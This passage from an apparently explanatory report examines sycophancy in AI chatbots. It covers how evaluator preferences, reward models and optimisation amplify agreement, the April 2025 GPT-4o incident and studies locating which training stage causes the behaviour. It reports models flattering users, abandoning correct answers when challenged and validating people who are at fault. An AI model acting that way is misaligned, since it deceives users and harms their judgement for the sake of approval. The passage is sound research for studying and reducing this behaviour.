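The result depends heavily on the assumption that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. Reward learning works only because this assumption is false. For example, a person who dislikes one blackout will dislike the next. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes that share the same value, and argue that the requirement stays just as large. But they assume that all the outcomes in a group tend to be achievable or unachievable together, which is doubtful for a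 group as broad as "the power stays on".

They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' law. Under mild conditions, however little information the developer can provide, optimising some learned reward by some limited amount does better than having no information. The theorem guarantees that this amount exists but gives no way to find it.

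## Sycophancy: one bias followed from evaluator to model

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when this makes its answers less accurate or its judgement less sound. The usual explanation is that evaluators like answers that agree with the user, the reward model learns this preference, and optimisation strengthens it. Researchers have measured sycophancy at each stage and in finished products, so we can check how much of the explanation holds.

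### Which agreement is sycophantic

Suppose a user says that people use only 10% of their brains and asks for help with a talk about it. A response can be warm and still correct the mistake. If a model makes the same claim when nobody has suggested it, the cause is ignorance rather than sycophancy, so researchers often ask a question with and without the user's opinion and compare the answers. A model is sometimes right to change its answer, for example when the user points out a real mistake in a calculation. Tests of how models respond to pressure therefore usually count only changes from a correct answer to a wrong one.

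*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants gave more positive feedback on arguments and poems when users said they liked or had written them. When the user challenged a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants sometimes switched to a wrong one, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. A wrong suggestion from a user who said they were "really not sure" lowered accuracy by up to 27%.

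Sycophancy is harder to test for in personal advice because there is often no correct answer. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses the term *social sycophancy* for responses that affirm the user's actions or self-image. For example, a user might write "I think I did something wrong," and the model might reply that their actions made sense. The reply contradicts what the user wrote but is still what they hoped to hear.

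Agreement is often appropriate, so counting all of it as sycophancy would exaggerate the problem. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) first label each of the user's claims as, for example, valid, refuted, contested or impossible to verify. They count agreement as sycophantic only when the claim needed correction or qualification.

### What evaluators prefer

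Sharma and colleagues looked for the bias in 15,000 comparisons that Anthropic had collected to train models to be helpful. GPT-4 labelled how the two responses in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and whether the response matched the user's beliefs. The researchers then used these features to predict which response people preferred, and were right on 71.3% of held-out comparisons, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

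All else equal, a single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by up to about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Evaluators also favoured truthful responses. These two preferences conflict only when the user is wrong, so the overall figures don't show which is stronger in those cases.

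Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions. For each, crowd workers chose between a response that convincingly endorsed the misconception and one that corrected it with an explanation. They mostly preferred the corrections, but less reliably for the harder misconceptions. The workers had no internet access and had not stated the false beliefs themselves. Some may have chosen the false answer because they couldn't tell it was false, rather than because they liked agreement.

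Bhattacharjee and colleagues repeated the search in three public datasets. HH-RLHF comes from Anthropic and includes the kind of helpfulness data that Sharma and colleagues used. Chatbot Arena contains votes by users of the public comparison site, and Community Alignment contains choices by annotators in five countries. An AI grader scored how much each response agreed with the user; in tests, it matched human labels about 92% of the time. The table shows, in percentage points, how often the preferred response agreed more with the user than the other response did, minus how often it agreed less.

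| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Refuted moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate. Their conclusion fits HH-RLHF better than Chatbot Arena, where voters favoured agreement most on moral claims that deserved correction. Even when people prefer agreement that is warranted, a reward model may learn to reward agreement in general.

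### How users rate flattering advice

Evaluators usually judge answers to other people's questions, but Cheng and colleagues studied people who discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. They randomly assigned 800 participants to an eight-round conversation with either a sycophantic model or one they had modified to be less affirming. Another 804 people read a single response to an imagined conflict in which most human readers had judged the person asking to be in the wrong.

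In both experiments, participants rated the sycophantic responses about 9% higher in quality. They also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. After the live conversations, those who had talked to the sycophantic model considered themselves 25% more in the right than the other group did and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. For the imagined conflicts, the differences were 62% and 28%.

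People's ratings therefore favoured advice that made them less willing to settle a dispute. The live conversations covered fairly minor conflicts, and the researchers measured people's intentions straight afterwards, not their later behaviour. Still, someone who rates advice immediately does so before seeing how the other person in the dispute reacts, and that other person never gets to rate it.

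The models people used were already affirming. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 of them Reddit posts whose writers had been voted at fault by the forum's readers. On average, the models cleared the writer in 51% of cases.

### What the reward model learns

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how evaluators' preferences affect the learned reward. Take a prompt that contains a false belief, and sort the possible responses into those that agree with it and those that correct it. Only comparisons between an agreeing and a correcting response can show which group deserves the higher reward. With unlimited comparisons, and evaluators who follow the choice formula with β = 1,

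average reward of agreeing responses − average reward of correcting responses = average of log( P(agreeing preferred) / P(correcting preferred) )

The average on the right covers all such mixed pairs. If evaluators prefer the agreeing response 73% of the time in every pair, the gap is log(0.73/0.27), or about 1 point.

Agreeing responses can win most comparisons with corrections and still have a lower average reward. Suppose an agreeing response is compared equally often with each of ten corrections. It beats each of the first nine 60% of the time but loses to the tenth, which is unusually clear, 99% of the time. It wins 54% of comparisons overall, yet its reward is 0.09 below the corrections' average, because the tenth correction's reward is higher by more than the other nine fall short combined.

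Shapira and colleagues then tested public reward models on factual questions with a user's false belief added. For each prompt, they had a language model write 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The corrections had the higher average score on most prompts, but the agreeing responses scored higher on roughly 30–40%, where the reward models would encourage agreement with the false belief. The language model was told whether to agree or correct, so its responses may differ from those a policy would give without that instruction.

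Sharma and colleagues found that the reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a sycophantic response higher than a bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions. When the correction included an explanation, the reward model usually scored the correction higher, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic response still won 45% of the time. The researchers had picked each sycophantic response from 4,096 candidates because a reward model scored it highest, so these figures apply to very persuasive flattery, not typical flattery.

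Evaluators might favour agreement because it seems kind to the user, or because they hold the same false belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when people judge answers to their own questions, since they share every misconception in the prompt. The large gap for refuted moral claims on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own questions, fits this conjecture. However, the three datasets differ in many other ways.

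### What optimisation does to agreement

The effect of optimisation follows from the result that the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to π₀ × exp(η × learned reward). Let A be 1 if a response agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't, and let r be its learned reward. Then

agreement after training − agreement before = Cov( A, exp(η × r) ) / average of exp(η × r)

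The covariance, Cov, and the average are both over the starting policy's responses. Training increases agreement exactly when the covariance is positive, which means that agreeing responses have larger values of exp(η × r) on average than the others. This follows because the trained policy's average of A is the starting policy's average of A × exp(η × r), divided by its average of exp(η × r). Subtracting the starting policy's average of A leaves the covariance divided by the average of exp(η × r).

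Suppose the starting policy agrees with a false belief 30% of the time, and every response that agrees scores 1 point higher than every response that corrects it. At η = 1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e, or about 2.72. Agreement rises to 0.3 × 2.72 / (0.3 × 2.72 + 0.7), or about 54%.

| Responses that score 1 point higher | Before training | η = 1 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing | 30% | 54% | 76% |
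| Correcting | 30% | 14% | 5% |

So the same optimisation can strengthen or reduce sycophancy, depending on the sign of the gap. Strong optimisation can also turn a slight bias into a large one, as in the earlier example of evaluators under strain.

The starting policy also matters. If it agrees with the false belief only 0.1% of the time, a 1-point gap raises agreement to just 0.27% at η = 1.

When rewards vary within each group, the difference in average reward between agreeing responses and corrections predicts only under light optimisation whether agreement will rise or fall. Suppose every correction scores 0, while 90% of agreeing responses score −1 and 10% score 4. Agreeing responses then have the lower average, −0.5, and at η = 0.1 agreement falls from 30% to 29%. At η = 1 it rises to 71%, because stronger optimisation gives much more weight to the agreeing responses that score 4.

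Shapira and colleagues tested the sign rule with best-of-n sampling. They used the reward model to score responses from a different language model, then divided the prompts by whether agreeing or correcting responses scored higher on average. As n increased, sycophancy rose on prompts where agreeing responses had scored higher and fell on the others. This confirms the predicted direction but not the formula's exact amounts.

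In a varied set of prompts, these opposite changes can partly cancel out, which may help explain why Sharma and colleagues found mixed results with the Claude 2 reward model. Best-of-n sampling made answers less likely to follow a user's wrong suggestion or repeat a user's mistake, but biased feedback and repeated mistakes became more common during reinforcement learning. Some sycophancy was already present when reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed too.

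### Penalising agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose to subtract a penalty from the learned reward whenever a response agrees with a false belief:

corrected reward = r − λ × A

They set the penalty, λ, just large enough to stop training from increasing agreement. In the example, a penalty of 1 point cancels the advantage of agreeing responses, which keeps agreement at its initial 30% but doesn't reduce it. They prove that, of all policies that don't increase agreement, the resulting one is the closest in KL distance to the policy that ordinary training would produce. It should therefore preserve as much as possible of what the policy would learn from the reward about other qualities.

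The method needs a program that can reliably detect agreement with a false belief. A general penalty on agreement would teach the policy to contradict users who are right, so the developer must know which beliefs are false. Users often imply a belief without stating it, and a response can endorse one by leaving out the objections. If the detector misses such cases, optimisation could teach the policy to replace open agreement with subtler forms.

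Shapira and colleagues did not train a policy with their penalty. They cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement score reduced sycophancy under best-of-n sampling. No one has tested whether the smallest sufficient penalty preserves more of the model's other abilities than a cruder one.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, the company knew something was wrong. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

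OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the episode to too much focus on short-term feedback. Its longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), reported that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, alongside changes to the use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

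The covariance theorem shows how this could happen even if the main reward stayed the same. Suppose the main reward scores corrections 1 point higher than agreement, while users' ratings score agreement 2 points higher. If the main reward has 80% of the weight and users' ratings have 20%, the combined reward scores corrections 0.4 points higher. With weights of 60% and 40%, it scores agreement 0.2 points higher, so training pushes the model towards agreement. These numbers are invented because OpenAI did not publish its weights. It also did not publish an experiment that removed one change at a time, and it called its explanation an early assessment.

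Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests of the model's behaviour gave mostly good results, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A trial with a small number of users suggested that people liked the new model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users.

The user trial was a poor check on this error because it relied on measures such as thumbs ratings, preferences between responses and how much people used the model. Training had just rewarded the model for earning thumbs-up ratings, so a sycophantic model would do well in the trial. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggest that people would rate such a model highly even when its advice served them badly.

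OpenAI said it would add tests of sycophancy to its release process and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials look good. It kept user ratings, which it described as often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Ratings can reveal failures that users notice, but a developer needs another way to catch errors that users like.

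### Measurements of newer models

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, including Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 3,298 messages written to invite agreement with doubtful claims. Depending on the model, 0.18% to 47.88% of responses agreed inappropriately. The average rate was 34.2% when users seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% when they seemed open to it. Because the messages were designed to provoke sycophancy, these rates don't describe everyday use. But the range shows that a model can be made helpful without a high rate of sycophancy.

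Information about the user made the problem worse. Before each message, the researchers added a one-paragraph profile of the fictional user who wrote it. Inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models, by 7.0 percentage points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else had little effect, so the models seem to have responded to the match between the profile and the message.

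The profile did not change the models' training, so part of the sycophancy that users encounter depends on what information about them a product gives the model. Developers of assistants with memory could leave out the profile when a question requires a factual correction.

### Is preference training the cause?

If learning from comparisons were the main cause of sycophancy, models should become much more sycophantic at that stage of training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested this on three small open models with published versions from each stage. They measured how often a model dropped a correct answer under increasingly forceful objections, agreed with a user's stated opinion, or gave socially sycophantic advice. The table shows the results in percent; for agreement with opinions, 50% would be neutral.

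| Test | Model | After pretraining | After imitation | After preference training | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping correct answers | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Agreeing with opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
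| Social sycophancy | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points. Most of the social sycophancy had appeared by the end of imitation training. The largest later rise, 11.7 points for OLMo 3 on opinions, came from reinforcement learning in which programs checked the answers, a stage that didn't use human preferences.

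These results are strong evidence against blaming preference training alone, but it may still have contributed. The imitation data contained many responses written by leading commercial models, which had already been through preference training. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the sycophancy their models learned by imitation could have come from that earlier training.

Different tests also measure behaviours with different origins. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, examined 13 model versions from five families. When a prompt contained a claim about the answer, even models that had only been pretrained shifted towards it, and they shifted more when the claim came from a professor than from a stranger known to be unreliable. Models could learn this from pretraining text, since what an expert says is usually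 good evidence.

The pretrained models were much less likely to drop an answer after hearing "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". Every later version did so more often than its pretrained counterpart, and the behaviour was already present after imitation training. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) likewise found that pretrained models generally give way much less to misleading cues (*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*).

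A low rate of changed answers can also be misleading. Yao and colleagues point out that a suggestion changes a model's answer only if its influence exceeds the margin by which the model initially favored that answer. Later training made the models much more certain, so they changed their answers less often when a wrong claim appeared in the prompt, even though the claim influenced them about as much as before or more. The same certainty would make them less likely to accept a justified correction when their answer was wrong.

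The clearest evidence that preference training can cause sycophancy comes from an experiment without human evaluators. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured how often OLMo 3 gave up a correct answer to a multiple-choice question when challenged. The rate rose from 12% to 32% during direct preference optimisation. For nearly half of the comparisons, OLMo 3's developers had simply treated a large model's response as better than a small model's. The large model was 22.5 times as likely as the small one to give way when challenged.

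The comparisons did not favor agreement with the user. About 6% of preferred responses and about 6% of rejected responses agreed with a view the user had expressed. When only one response in a pair endorsed a false belief, it was preferred in 10.6% of cases. Someone inspecting the data would have had reason to expect training to reduce sycophancy.

Blank and colleagues attribute the increase to what the method learns from such comparisons. The reward that best fits them is the logarithm of the ratio between the large model's probability of giving a response and the small model's. Raising that reward moves the trained policy towards whatever the large model does more often than the small one, including giving way to objections that appear nowhere in the data. Across 15 pairs of models, the ratio of their sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained policy's rate. Removing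 the 60,000 comparisons that seemed most responsible didn't help, because the influence was spread thinly over the whole dataset.

Preference training doesn't always have this effect. The studies by Yang, Yao and Blank and their colleagues all found that it made Tülu 3, whose comparisons came from a wide mix of models, slightly less likely to give way when challenged. When Blank and colleagues replaced Tülu 3's responses with ones from the same large and small models, sycophancy more than doubled instead. For OLMo 3, they also kept the responses but swapped the labels, so that the small model's response always counted as better. The trained policy then gave way 0.6% of the time, compared with 35% under the original labels.
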